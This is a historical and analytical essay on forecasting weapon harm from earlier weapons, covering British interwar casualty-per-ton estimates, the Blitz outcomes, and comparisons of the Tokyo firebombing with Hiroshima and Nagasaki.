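# Whether earlier destructive weapons predict the harms of more powerful later ones

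## How harm is forecast from earlier weapons

Most forecasts of what a new weapon will do extrapolate from the observed effects of older weapons. The British government did this routinely during the Second World War. Its Ministry of Home Security, which ran civil defence, developed methods for measuring what bombs did to buildings and people, and in November 1945 a team with experience of that work spent a month in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The British Mission to Japan published the results in *The effects of the atomic bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946).

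According to the foreword to the report of the British Mission to Japan, air attacks grew heavier throughout the war, but until August 1945 anyone who knew the weight of an attack could predict the damage from past experience "with some degree of accuracy". The atomic bomb then brought destruction far beyond that of earlier raids, along with what the foreword calls "new phenomena", and civil defence as a whole needed rethinking. The Mission still extrapolated from past attacks. Its task was to estimate what the same bomb would do to a British city, and it based that estimate on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

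### Capacity, harm and the four factors

Forecasters can easily confuse a weapon's destructive capacity with its realised harm. Destructive capacity is the damage a weapon could do if someone used it under stated conditions, while realised harm is the deaths, injuries and damage that actually follow. Thermonuclear weapons, or hydrogen bombs, have enormous destructive capacity, but no one has died from their use in war. In *History and Nuclear Rationality*, the political scientist John Mueller discusses a remark by the historian John Lewis Gaddis that nobody in 1950 anticipated that the United States and the Soviet Union would soon point tens of thousands of these weapons at each other and never use one.

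Four factors connect a weapon to the number of people it kills:

D = N × A × p × f

Here D is the number of deaths, N the number of weapons used, A the area each one affects, p the number of people per unit of area, and f the share of people in those areas who die. The equation is an accounting identity, so it holds for any weapon, provided that p and f are averages over the affected area and the areas do not overlap. To predict deaths with it, a forecaster has to supply the other four numbers and say where each comes from.

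An invented case shows how it works. An air force drops 10 bombs on a city. Each affects half a square kilometre, 4,000 people live on each square kilometre, and 5 per cent of the people in the affected area die:

D = 10 × 0.5 × 4,000 × 0.05 = 1,000

Suppose 10 bombs each affect 0.5 square kilometres of a city with 4,000 residents per square kilometre, and kill 5 per cent of the people in those areas, or 1,000 people. If a new bomb affects 5 square kilometres, a forecaster who changes only the area expects 10 bombs to kill 10,000. But if the air force drops only two and half the residents have already left, the death toll is still 1,000 (2 × 5 × 2,000 × 0.05). If all 10 fall on the full city and start fires that trap people, raising the share killed to 20 per cent, 40,000 die, 40 times as many as with the earlier bombs.

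Two of the factors, the area A and the fraction killed f, depend on where the forecaster draws the boundary. The British Mission estimated that the share of people killed at Hiroshima fell from 95 per cent within a quarter of a mile to half of one per cent beyond a mile and a half. Widening the circle therefore raises A and lowers f, so neither figure means much without the other. Density is easier to deal with. The Mission followed the custom of British bomb research and assumed a standard density of 45 people per acre, roughly that of the central London boroughs, so that it could compare bombs that had fallen on crowded and sparse districts.

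### Four ways of extrapolating

A forecaster can estimate the factors using a fixed multiplier (such as deaths per ton), a physical scaling law, a trend over time, or the record of similar events. Each method holds something different constant.

The simplest forecasting method is to use a fixed multiplier, such as the casualty rate per ton, which is the number of people killed and injured divided by the tons of bombs dropped. If 100 tons caused 500 casualties, the rate is 5 per ton, and 10,000 tons should cause 50,000. British planners relied on a rate of this kind before 1940. Anyone who uses one assumes that every ton, from the first to the last, affects an area of the same size, with the same number of people in it and the same share of them hurt. However, later bombs may fall on ruins and on streets that people have left.

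A multiplier can also be based on deaths per weapon, but it is then reliable only to the extent that the weapons are alike. The British Mission put the standard death toll of a German V2 rocket at about 15, and that of an atomic bomb in British conditions at about 50,000. Even careful records of V2 attacks would not have yielded the second figure.

### The cube-root rule for blast

A scaling law is a formula for how an effect grows with the size of the weapon. It requires fewer assumptions than a multiplier because it predicts only the physical effect, which doesn't depend on where people are. It does assume that the same physical process causes the damage from both the smaller and the larger weapon. The best-known example is for blast, the wave of high pressure that spreads outward from an explosion.

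Let W be the yield, meaning the energy of the explosion, given as the weight of TNT that would release the same energy. Let R be the distance at which the air pressure jumps by some chosen amount ΔP. In open air that jump depends on W, on R, and on the undisturbed air, which has a normal pressure P₀ and a density. Pressure has the units of energy per volume, so W divided by P₀R³ is a pure number. No other pure number can be built from these four quantities, since nothing cancels the units of the density. The jump, as a multiple of normal pressure, can therefore depend on that number alone:

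ΔP / P₀ = F(W / P₀R³)

where F is some fixed function. Two explosions in the same air produce the same pressure jump where W/R³ is the same for both. It follows that

R₂ / R₁ = (W₂ / W₁)^(1/3)

and, since the area of a circle goes with the square of its radius,

A₂ / A₁ = (W₂ / W₁)^(2/3)

A bomb with eight times the yield has twice the blast radius and affects four times the area. This is because a sphere of twice the radius holds eight times as much air, and compressing all of it to the same degree takes eight times the energy. Large bombs are therefore wasteful, because each ton of yield affects half as much ground. Eight of the smaller bombs, well spaced, would cover twice the area of the large one.

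The British Mission illustrated the same cube-root rule for lay readers. It expected 20,000 tons of TNT, President Truman's figure for the Hiroshima bomb, to raise the pressure by about 10 pounds per square inch at half a mile. To convey what this meant, it asked readers to imagine a model town at one inch to the foot, with a bomb above it more than twice as large as the biggest British "blockbuster", which weighed about six tons with its case. At this scale of 1 to 12, the rule divides 20,000 tons by the cube of 12, or 1,728, which gives about 11.6 tons.

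Comparing yields alone overstates how much more damage a larger bomb does. In the announcement reprinted in the Manhattan Engineer District's *The Atomic Bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, Truman said the atomic bomb had more than 2,000 times the blast power of the British Grand Slam, the largest bomb until then. Blast radius grows with the cube root of yield, so 2,000 times the yield means about 12.6 times the radius and about 160 times the area. That is still a very large increase, but a forecaster who multiplied Grand Slam's damage by 2,000 would have overestimated the atomic bomb's damage by a factor of more than 12.

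The rule predicts pressure well but damage only approximately. It requires the height of the explosion to grow in the same proportion as the radius, and it ignores the shape of the ground. The British Mission found that a mountain ridge in Nagasaki had screened almost all of a smaller valley. A larger explosion also pushes for longer. Ordinary bombs usually damaged part of a large building, whereas the atomic blast engulfed whole buildings and pushed them askew. Extrapolating from much smaller charges, the Mission judged that the blast damage in the two cities was somewhat less than 20,000 tons should have caused, and suspected that it did not know well enough how damage per ton falls as bombs get bigger.

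A formula based on earlier weapons has no term for a new way of killing. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, in *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (1946), divided the bomb's energy into heat, radiation and blast, and called radiation new. Conventional explosions release no penetrating radiation, and their heat is dangerous only at close range. The British Mission traced 23 people who had been in an unusually strong concrete building less than 250 yards from the centre of damage in Hiroshima. The building stood, and nearly everyone in it could walk to hospital. Between the sixth and the seventeenth day 21 of them died, probably all from radiation, although a forecast based only on blast would have counted them as survivors.

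### Trends and classes of events

Forecasters can also set physics aside and look at how fast weapons have improved. In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, measured explosives by the weight of TNT that one kilogram of each could replace. Assuming exponential progress from gunpowder onwards, it found that the Nagasaki bomb was a discontinuity equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. With a linear trend, or without the early gunpowder figure, the jump was still more than 3,000 years. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, reports that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best was 4,500 times as effective, and by 1960 five million times.

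Projecting a trend assumes that whatever drove past improvement will keep driving it at a similar pace. That assumption failed for explosives because the energy in chemical bonds limited conventional explosives but not nuclear weapons. The size of the change depends on the measure, however. AI Impacts compared costs in 2014 dollars. A ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920, while the same explosive energy from an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 counting only the expense of building one more bomb, and about $111,000 including the development programme. On this measure the bomb was no clear advance. AI Impacts calls its evidence weak, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, so the comparison may make conventional bombs look cheaper than they were. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests finding measures that do not change abruptly and forecasting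 those. This helps with budgets but would have been little help to a civil defence planner in 1940, who needed to know what one aircraft could carry.

The last method treats the next event as another member of a class of past events, such as air raids or wars. The forecaster assumes that the same process produces the new event, and that the record is long enough to include the rare large cases. Fire in air raids shows why the second assumption matters. The British Mission observed that fire was seldom a major cause of death in conventional bombing, but the exceptions included Hamburg and Tokyo, where the number of dead approached that in Hiroshima. In a hypothetical record of 19 raids in which fire killed 50 people each, the average is 50. A twentieth raid in which fire killed 40,000 would raise the average above 2,000. In a heavy-tailed distribution like this, a few extreme events account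 for much of the total, so averages from short records mislead.

The forecast also depends on which class of earlier cases is chosen. In 1945 a forecaster could have grouped the atomic bomb with air raids, explosives or new weapons in general, and each class has a different record of harm.

Real forecasts mix these methods. To estimate the damage to a British city, the British Mission assumed 15 houses to the acre and expected houses to be beyond repair out to one mile from the centre. A circle of that radius covers about 2,000 acres, which gives about 30,000 houses. Brick houses of the European kind were rare in Japan, so the Mission extrapolated the one-mile figure from a few isolated examples, including a building that had collapsed at 700 yards, and from its knowledge of bombing in Europe. It warned that the estimate was too high for an average town, because few British towns are that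 dense across a circle four to five miles wide, and too low in that the housing figures covered blast but not fire. The Mission also assumed a single bomb with the power and burst height of those used in 1945, so it estimated the damage one such bomb could do, not how many an enemy might drop or whether it would drop any.

### Two conclusions from the same history

People draw opposite lessons from this record. One is that each step in weapons has been worse than the last, so the next will be worse again. H. G. Wells reasoned this way before atomic bombs existed. The narrator of his novel *The World Set Free* (1914) looks back on the nineteenth and twentieth centuries as a time when the energy at human command kept increasing, and with it the power to destroy, while there was "no increase whatever in the ability to escape". In terms of the four factors, A keeps growing and nothing brings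 f down. The argument holds only if both are true and people go on using the weapons they build. If shelter, warning or evacuation improved as fast as the weapons did, a growing A would not necessarily mean more deaths.

The other lesson drawn from earlier weapons is that alarms about them were exaggerated, so the present alarm probably is too. This forecast treats past alarms as the reference class and judges them by the harm that actually occurred. In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2009) argues that nuclear weapons have had at best a quite limited effect on history and have been a substantial waste of money. Times Higher Education's review of the book reports that he also finds their spread surprisingly slow, given the predictions of disaster in every decade. Mueller attributes the absence of another world war to the leaders who ran world affairs after 1945. He writes that they were the people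 who had tried desperately to prevent the war they had just been through, or those people's intellectual heirs, and that it was plausible even then that they would avoid a repeat. Applying this lesson to a new weapon requires assuming that the people who control it will have similar reasons to hold back.

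## British forecasts of air-raid deaths before 1940

Between the wars the British government forecast air-raid casualties by assuming a fixed number of casualties per ton of bombs. The raids of 1940 and 1941 tested that assumption. *Problems of Social Policy* (Titmuss, 1950), the volume of the official war history on evacuation, hospitals and the care of people who lost their homes, provides most of the figures for both the forecast and the outcome. Titmuss worked from government papers and could trace the casualty rate to its source.

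### Fifty casualties per ton

In 1917 and 1918 German aeroplanes raided London twice by day and sixteen times by night. In 1924 the Air Staff, which planned for the Royal Air Force (RAF), derived a general rate from the night raids. They had caused 1,088 casualties (270 killed and 818 injured), and the Air Staff believed that 21 tons of bombs had fallen:

1,088 casualties / 21 tons ≈ 52 casualties per ton

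The Air Staff rounded this to 50 casualties per ton and assumed that a third of them would die. *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of Titmuss's book, gives two other rates it could have used: 121 per ton for the two day raids on London, and 16 per ton for the whole country over the whole of the First World War, in which about 300 tons fell. The national rate was close to that in large British cities in 1940–41, but only by accident, since it included bombs that fell where few people lived. The Air Staff had good reason to want a figure for crowded places.

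The London figure had its own faults, which Titmuss listed in a footnote to his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*. Two of the sixteen raids caused over 40 per cent of the casualties, but they also accounted for more than a third of the tonnage, so leaving them out would lower the rate only to about 48. The more serious weakness is that the average rested on very few events. At a printing works in Long Acre, 123 people were killed or injured, more than a tenth of the total for all sixteen raids.

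The Air Staff also counted 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush for a shelter. Hospitals would have to treat such people, but their number would not necessarily rise in proportion to the weight of German bombs. The official history of the air war put the tonnage at about 24.5, not 21. Removing these 158 casualties and using the higher tonnage gives 930 / 24.5, or about 38 per ton. These changes would have lowered the multiplier by about a quarter, but it would still have been about twice the rate that British cities later experienced.

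The rate stayed at 50, but the expected tonnage kept rising. The heaviest German raid on London in the First World War had dropped three tons. By 1922 Lord Balfour, then presiding over the Committee of Imperial Defence, the government's main defence planning body, thought a continental enemy could drop 75 tons a day indefinitely. The table applies the rate of 50 to later estimates.

| Date of estimate | Tons an enemy might drop in a day | Casualties at 50 per ton |
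|---|---|---|
| 1924 | 100 (first day) | 5,000 |
| 1934 | 150 | 7,500 |
| 1937 | 644 | 32,200 |
| 1937, exceptional first day | 3,500 | 175,000 |
| 1939 | 700 (average for a fortnight) | 35,000 |

The Air Staff estimated the tonnage of bombs in some detail. For the 1937 estimate, it assumed that Germany would have 1,710 bombers able to carry 2,250 tons a day. It subtracted a third for attacks on France, then allowed for British fighters, guns, bad weather and forced landings, and arrived at 644 tons. Nobody gave the casualty rate similar attention. Titmuss found that by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments did not know where the figure of 50 casualties per ton came from. The Ministry of Health had no means of disputing the Air Staff's estimates and could only work out what they implied.

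### Barcelona and the rate of 72

More recent evidence came from the Spanish Civil War. According to the reports that reached London, 42 tons of bombs killed 1,000 people and injured 2,000 in Barcelona in March 1938, or about 71 casualties per ton. The Air Raid Precautions Department of the Home Office adopted a rate of 72 per ton: 24 dead, 24 seriously injured and 24 slightly injured. The equal split between serious and slight injuries was arbitrary, but the Department used these numbers to calculate how many first-aid parties, first-aid posts and rescue parties the country needed.

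About six months after it began using the new rate, the Home Office received figures for nearly the whole of the war in Barcelona. There, 730 tons of bombs had killed 3.5 people per ton and injured 13.7, or 17.2 casualties per ton. If those figures include the March raids, 6 per cent of the bombs had caused about a quarter of the casualties. The Home Office had taken its rate from a few exceptionally deadly days. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the officials concerned saw the lower figure, or what they thought of it.

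*Rhetoric and Reality in Air Warfare* (Biddle, 2002) offers a wider explanation for such lapses. British and American airmen watched the air battles in Spain but largely dismissed results that contradicted their beliefs, arguing that this was not a "first-class" war between major states. Unlike the March raids, the later average did not fit the existing belief in the power of bombing.

### The 1937 forecast and the preparations

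When the Committee of Imperial Defence considered compensation for civilian deaths and injuries in 1937, it assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. *References to Unpublished Sources*, Titmuss's list of the papers he used, dates the forecast to 1 June 1937. At 50 casualties per ton, the forecast's 1,800,000 casualties imply 36,000 tons of bombs, or 600 tons a day, close to the Air Staff's estimate of that January. The casualty figures in these plans covered only high explosive, and many officials thought gas and incendiary bombs might add to them. *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939* (Overy, 1992) reports that the Air Staff also told the Committee to expect 20,000 casualties in London on the first day and 150,000 within a week.

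Other departments used these numbers to estimate what they would need. In 1938–39 the Ministry of Health calculated that it might need between 1,000,000 and 2,800,000 hospital beds, depending on how long patients stayed. The Home Office expected coffins to take 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime. In April 1939 the Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms.

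A committee on property damage used the same kind of multiplier. Air raids in the First World War had done damage worth about £14,250 per ton of bombs on average, but £35,000 per ton in the twelve months to May 1918. Like the officials who forecast deaths, the committee used the rate from the worst period. It concluded that the country might lose £550 million of property in three weeks, about 5 per cent of all its buildings and their contents.

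### The error in tonnage and the error in the rate

Air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war. Titmuss compares forecast and outcome in the chapter *Arithmetic of Stress*, where he also reports 86,000 serious and 149,000 slight injuries. He cites an estimate that about 71,000 metric tons of bombs, flying bombs and rockets hit the United Kingdom.

| | 1937 forecast | Whole war |
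|---|---|---|
| Duration | 60 days | 2,019 days |
| Tons | 36,000 (implied) | 71,000 |
| Killed | 600,000 | 60,000 |
| Killed and injured | 1,800,000 | 295,000 |
| Casualties per ton | 50 | about 4 |

The total tonnage dropped was about twice what the forecast implied, but it fell much more slowly. The forecast was for 36,000 tons in two months, whereas only about 35,000 tons fell in all of 1940, the heaviest year. A government expecting 600 tons a day had to prepare for far more patients at once than one expecting the same tonnage over a year.

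Comparing the forecast of 50 casualties per ton with the actual 4 overstates the error in the forecast rate, because the 4 is an average over every place where a bomb landed. For night raids on large cities in 1940–41, Titmuss estimated that a ton of high explosive killed four or five people and injured 10 to 15, for a total of 15 to 20 casualties. The forecast rate was therefore about three times too high for crowded places. The rest of the difference arose because most bombs fell outside them. Of the 57,000 tons that fell on the country before the end of 1941, only about 8,200 landed in the London region, the target that had dominated pre-war planning.

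London offers a closer comparison, because the Air Ministry had expected nearly 10,000 tons of bombs to fall on it in the first fortnight, causing almost 500,000 casualties at 50 casualties per ton. Piloted German aircraft dropped roughly that tonnage on the London region over the whole war. Flying bombs and rockets added almost 3,000 tons, and all these attacks together caused about 150,000 casualties there.

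*The expected holocaust* (2008), a post on Airminded, a website about the history of air power, built a more extreme forecast from the official assumptions. It used 3,500 tons of bombs on the first day, 700 tons on each later day and 48 people killed or seriously injured per ton. Over sixty days this gives more than two million casualties, roughly ten times the actual number for the whole war. The post also puts the forecast at about 100 times the intensity of the worst month of the Blitz, the German bombing campaign of September 1940 to May 1941. Its own figures suggest a ratio nearer 70, with over 1.1 million casualties forecast for the first month compared with over 16,000 in September 1940.

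The tonnage figures are less certain than the casualty figures. Until September 1941 only selected areas kept a bomb census, so for most of the Blitz British officials multiplied the estimated number of German sorties by an assumed bomb load to estimate tonnage. *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45*, an appendix to Titmuss's book, compares the British figures for seven heavy raids with the German air force's, which are 2.7 times as high. *Tons of High Explosive aimed at United Kingdom Cities*, a table from German sources in another volume of the official history, lists 18,800 tons for the major night raids on London alone, more than double the British estimate for the London region.

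The German totals cover bombs aimed at London, not all of which landed there. Bombs fell in the sea, in rivers and in remote country. But if the totals were right, more of the forecasting error would lie in the casualties expected per ton and less in the expected tonnage. The number of casualties would be the same, so a larger tonnage would mean fewer casualties per ton. At 18,800 tons, the rate would fall from 15–20 casualties per ton to about 7 or 8, and the pre-war multiplier would be six or seven times too high.

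The forecasters misjudged the pace of the attack partly because they expected the German air force to open the war with a "knock-out blow" against London. Overy found that the Germans had built their air force mainly to support armies, that its manual forbade terror attacks on cities, and that the Germans concluded from surveys in 1939 that it could not carry out a serious strategic campaign against Britain. The British also overestimated bombing accuracy. The Air Ministry assumed that 27 aircraft flying at 20,000 feet could drop 40 tons of bombs inside a square measuring a quarter of a mile on each side. Biddle writes that when Britain checked its own night bombing in 1941, it found that only about one crew in five had dropped its bombs within five miles of the target.

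British defences improved as well. Most pre-war planners doubted that fighters could stop bombers, because an aircraft crossing the coast could reach London in about ten minutes. Airminded's *Facing Armageddon* calculates that the radar stations of 1939, with a range of about 120 miles, lengthened the warning to between 30 and 40 minutes. Fighters could then weaken the daylight attack.

### Why each ton hurt fewer people

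The multiplier could hold only if London stayed as crowded and exposed as it was in 1917–18. Titmuss objected that this could not last even if the forecast came true. Thousands of tons of bombs a day would drive people out of the city, kill some and put others in hospitals elsewhere, so within days each further ton would cause fewer casualties.

Bombs caused far more casualties in densely populated areas. In the London region between January and May 1941, a ton of bombs caused 2.9 casualties where fewer than five people lived per acre, and about 20 where more than forty did. People could therefore reduce their danger by moving a short distance. In outer boroughs such as Wandsworth and Hampstead, casualties per 1,000 residents were about a third of those in central boroughs such as Bermondsey.

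Evacuation reduced the population across London. *Argument of Strain*, the next chapter of Titmuss's book, estimates that Greater London's civilian population fell by about 17 per cent between June and the end of September 1939. Many people returned, and another 12 per cent left between June 1940 and June 1941.

Shelters reduced the share of people hurt, although most Londoners did not use them. In November 1940 about 13 per cent of the population slept in communal shelters, including tube stations, 27 per cent slept in domestic shelters, and the other 60 per cent stayed in their homes. The Ministry of Home Security studied several south London boroughs that German aircraft attacked that December and found that only about half the people with a shelter close by had used it. The Ministry estimated that if all of them had done so, 250-kilogram bombs would have killed or seriously injured half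 as many people.

That estimate gives a rough value for the protection. Let r be the risk in a shelter as a fraction of the risk outside one. With half the people sheltered, the average risk is (1 + r)/2. With everyone sheltered it is r, which the Ministry put at half as much:

r = ½ × (1 + r)/2, so r = 1/3

If 40 per cent of Londoners slept in shelters and ran a third of the risk, casualties would be about 27 per cent lower than with nobody sheltered. Suppose the population was also 15 per cent below its pre-war level. Starting from the corrected rate for 1917–18:

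38 × 0.85 × 0.73 ≈ 24 casualties per ton

This is not far above the 15 to 20 that Titmuss found. The calculation is crude because it treats slight injuries like serious ones and ignores the Londoners who had already sheltered in tube stations in 1917–18. But it suggests that three ordinary corrections, to the old data, the density and the share of people exposed, can account for most of the error in the rate. Titmuss thought the gap was far too wide for technical and statistical reasons alone to explain. He also blamed exaggerated ideas about bombing, the uncritical use of historical evidence and a lack of research on high explosive, which the government had been unwilling to fund.

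In 1940–43 a ton of bombs caused about 50 per cent more casualties by day, when people were in factories, offices and streets, than by night. Planners had expected day raids, but they had taken their casualty multiplier from night raids, so the German switch to night raids does not explain why the multiplier was too high. No raid on Britain started a fire on the scale of those that later destroyed much of Hamburg and Tokyo.

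New research only partly improved the forecasts. In June 1940 two scientists attached to the Ministry of Home Security, J. D. Bernal and F. Garwood, predicted the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on a typical town, using Coventry as their example. A government book of 1947 claimed that the raid on Coventry in November 1940 had confirmed their figures for damage and casualties exactly. Titmuss pointed out that only 330 bombers had taken part and that they had dropped half as many bombs as the forecast assumed. If the totals did match, each bomb had done about twice the harm the scientists expected, and this error had offset their overestimate of the number of bombs.

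### Homes and other losses

Pre-war planners overestimated deaths from bombing, but Titmuss concluded that they underestimated how much housing each ton of bombs would damage. A government committee had expected the first year of a major war to leave at least 500,000 houses destroyed or beyond repair and another one to two million substantially damaged. By May 1944 bombing had destroyed about 175,000 houses and made another 201,000 temporarily uninhabitable. About three million more had lighter damage, although officials counted a house again each time a bomb damaged it. Titmuss's conclusion allowed for this double counting and for an attack lighter than planners had expected.

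He estimated from the London raids of September to November 1940 that one ton of bombs destroyed 10 houses, made 25 temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged 80. It left 80 people temporarily homeless and 35 permanently homeless. For every civilian killed, about 35 were bombed out of their homes. The rate per ton was no more stable for houses than for people. A single flying bomb, with a warhead of about one ton, could damage around 1,000 houses in the most densely built parts of London, compared with 115 for an average ton in 1940.

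Evacuation and shelters lowered the casualty rate but did not protect houses, so more survivors needed somewhere to live. Officials had concentrated on hospitals and burial, and about 2,250,000 people became homeless by June 1941. The Spectator (1950), reviewing Titmuss's book, remarked that the problem seemed to have taken the authorities almost completely by surprise.

The casualty rate also left out deaths that bombs did not cause directly. Titmuss compared fatal accidents among children and people over 65 in the early war years with the average for 1937–38, and found 6,497 additional deaths. Babies suffocated in crowded, improvised beds, children drowned in emergency water tanks, and old people fell in the blackout. The additional deaths in these two age groups alone equalled about a tenth of the deaths from enemy action.

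### The forecast of mass panic

Officials feared that bombing would break civilian morale as well as kill people. In the winter of 1917–18 more than 100,000 Londoners had sheltered in the tubes night after night, although perhaps only half a dozen aircraft were attacking. A government committee inferred in 1924 that the effect on morale in a future war would be "out of all proportion greater" than the physical effect. In 1931 planners considered a police cordon around London to prevent people from fleeing in disorder. Later in the decade the Commissioner of Police asked for some 17,000 regular troops, in addition to 20,000 reserve constables, to control crowds.

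In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Combined with the government's figures for dead and injured, that ratio implied three to four million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in six months. Because the psychiatric estimate was a multiple of the physical one, it also multiplied any error in the assumed 50 casualties per ton. Contrary evidence was available here too. In May 1939 the professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry that the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute psychoses or neuroses.

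During the raids, the number of patients with neurotic illnesses at British hospitals and clinics fell, and so did suicides. Ministry of Home Security researchers found that damage to workers' homes explained most absence from work. People who permanently lost their homes missed about six days on average. The government worried about the thousands of people who walked out of bombed cities each evening to sleep in the country, but they missed no more work than those who stayed.

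Titmuss thought the experts had used the wrong comparison. They had little experience of civilians under bombing, so they reasoned from soldiers in the First World War, sometimes only from those who had broken down. They also assumed that civilians would cope worse than soldiers because they lacked uniforms and military discipline. He suggested that shelters, evacuation and useful work helped people relieve the strain, and that imagining air attack may have been worse than living through it. About 500,000 fewer people left Greater London during the bombing than around the outbreak of war.

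Historians still disagree about how much distress the hospital figures missed. *Civilian Morale During the Second World War* re-examined the medical evidence and found little sign that admissions for formal mental illness had risen appreciably. It left open whether distress had appeared as physical complaints, such as stomach trouble without an ulcer. Croft (2016), in *Rethinking civilian neuroses in the Second World War*, notes that later writers have rarely challenged Titmuss's account. Her doctoral thesis of the same year found that wartime doctors disagreed about how common civilian neurosis was, and argued that official policy had helped to create the belief that it was rare. The forecast of millions of acute cases was still wrong, but low admissions cannot show how many people suffered without seeking treatment.

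The fear of panic also affected shelter policy. The government worried that deep shelters would produce a "deep shelter mentality", with people refusing to come out. It did not realise how many people used shelters just to sleep. It accepted tube stations as shelters only after Londoners had occupied them in September 1940.

### Planning for the worst, and Munich

Titmuss defended the planners, arguing that they had a duty to consider the worst and could not have known that Germany would wait a year before bombing London or would attack less heavily than expected. The government also organised evacuation and shelters because it expected heavy casualties, and these precautions account for part of the gap between forecast and actual deaths.

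Planning for the worst is easiest to defend for hospitals and rescue services, where too little provision could lead to deaths. Even there, overestimates did harm. According to The Spectator, hospitals emptied their beds when war broke out by sending patients home to recover without treatment. Planning for the worst also requires everyone to remember that the figure is a worst case. The Air Staff had called 50 per ton "fair to assume" for crowded areas, and the departments that used the figure gradually came to treat it as fact.

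Ministers deciding whether to risk war needed to know what was likely as well as what was possible. In September 1938, at Munich, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take part of Czechoslovakia. Three years later Winston Churchill, by then prime minister, complained in a letter to the Chief of the Air Staff, quoted by Biddle, that the RAF's predictions of destruction had greatly misled the government. He wrote that Britain had provided 750,000 beds for air-raid casualties and never needed more than 6,000. He said the exaggeration had depressed the statesmen of the time and played "a definite part" in the desertion of Czechoslovakia.

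There is evidence that the fear was real. Shortly before Munich, General Sir Edmund Ironside wrote in his diary, quoted by Overy, that Britain could not expose itself to German air attack: "We simply commit suicide if we do." Such statements do not show how much the fear of bombing weighed against other reasons for avoiding war. The highest official rate, 72 per ton, cannot have influenced the decision at Munich, because the Home Office began using it only at the end of 1938, though the multiplier of 50 and the forecast of 600,000 dead were already circulating. Churchill, moreover, was trying in 1941 to temper the RAF's claims for a new bombing offensive, and he had helped to spread the alarm himself. In 1934 he had told the House of Commons that continuous air attack would drive at least three or four million people out of London.

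## From firebombing to the atomic bomb in 1945

The British Air Staff's rate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs was about three times too high for London but less than half the rate at Tokyo. According to *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki*, 279 American bombers dropped 1,667 tons on Tokyo on the night of 9 March 1945 and killed or injured about 185,000 people, or 111 per ton. Yet 93 American raids on Japanese cities averaged about 3.3 casualties per ton, slightly below the 4 per ton in Britain over the whole war. The rate at Tokyo was more than 30 times the campaign average, and fire accounts for much of the difference.

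### Fire and the death toll

High explosive bombs damage what is near them, while incendiary bombs start fires that keep spreading after the bombers have left. The area these fires destroy depends on the wind, the building materials and the gaps between houses, as well as the weight of bombs. Fire can also kill a larger share of people because it blocks streets, and because shelters that stop splinters and falling masonry protect less well against heat and smoke.

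When many fires start at almost the same time over a wide area, they can merge into a firestorm, whose rising air draws in strong winds from all sides. British bombers started one in Hamburg in July 1943. *The Effects of the Atomic Bombings*, a chapter of the 1946 report by the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, describes another in Hiroshima. The natural wind there blew at about 5 miles per hour, but two to three hours after the explosion the air rushing towards the fire reached 30 to 40 miles per hour. The fire burned out a roughly circular area of 4.4 square miles. Strong natural winds usually produce a conflagration instead, according to a study of the Japanese casualties by the Dirkwood Corporation. A conflagration advances with the wind, as the Tokyo fire did.

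The same study analysed fires in nine German cities and then applied similar procedures to Hiroshima. Earlier work had suggested that the share of people killed by a fire was related to its peak power density, the highest rate at which it released heat per unit of area. The study drew separate curves of this relationship for four kinds of building or shielding. If the relationship holds, the share of people a fire kills depends on its intensity and their protection, regardless of what started it. Experience from Hamburg could then have helped to forecast fire deaths from an atomic bomb, but forecasters would still have needed to know that the bomb would start a mass fire.

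A few attacks caused most of the civilian deaths in Japan. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey (1946) estimated in its summary report that nine months of air attack caused about 806,000 civilian casualties, including 330,000 deaths, and that burns were the main cause. The Tokyo raid of 9 March accounted for almost a quarter of the casualties. That raid and the two atomic bombs together caused about three fifths of the deaths. Many other extremely destructive attacks caused comparatively few casualties, so the area a raid destroyed did not reliably indicate how many people it killed.

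### The Survey's comparison

The Survey compared the two atomic attacks with the Tokyo raid, which it considered the most effective single attack on a city, and with the average of the 93 raids.

| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki | Tokyo, 9 March | Average of 93 urban attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planes | 1 | 1 | 279 | 173 |
| Bomb load | 1 atomic | 1 atomic | 1,667 tons | 1,129 tons |
| People per square mile | 35,000 | 65,000 | 130,000 | unknown |
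| Square miles destroyed | 4.7 | 1.8 | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 70,000–80,000 | 35,000–40,000 | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Injured | 70,000 | 40,000 | 102,000 | 1,830 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 15,000 | 20,000 | 5,300 | 1,000 |
| Casualties per square mile destroyed | 32,000 | 43,000 | 11,800 | 2,000 |

The Nagasaki bomb destroyed the same area as the average raid and killed about 20 times as many people. A forecaster who assumed the average raid's death rate per square mile destroyed would have expected about 1,850 deaths.

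*The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* also estimates how many ordinary bombs would have matched the atomic ones. At Hiroshima, causing the same physical damage would have taken about 1,600 tons of bombs, three quarters of it incendiary, and causing comparable casualties would have taken another 500 tons or so of fragmentation bombs. At 10 tons per aircraft, that is 210 B-29s, the heavy bombers used against Japan. The estimate for Nagasaki was 120 aircraft, but hills had limited the damage there, and the Survey thought that the same bomb would have had the effect of 270 over a larger, open target. These estimates assume daylight attacks with full loads. The Tokyo bombers carried about 6 tons each, so matching Hiroshima at that load would have taken about 350 of them.

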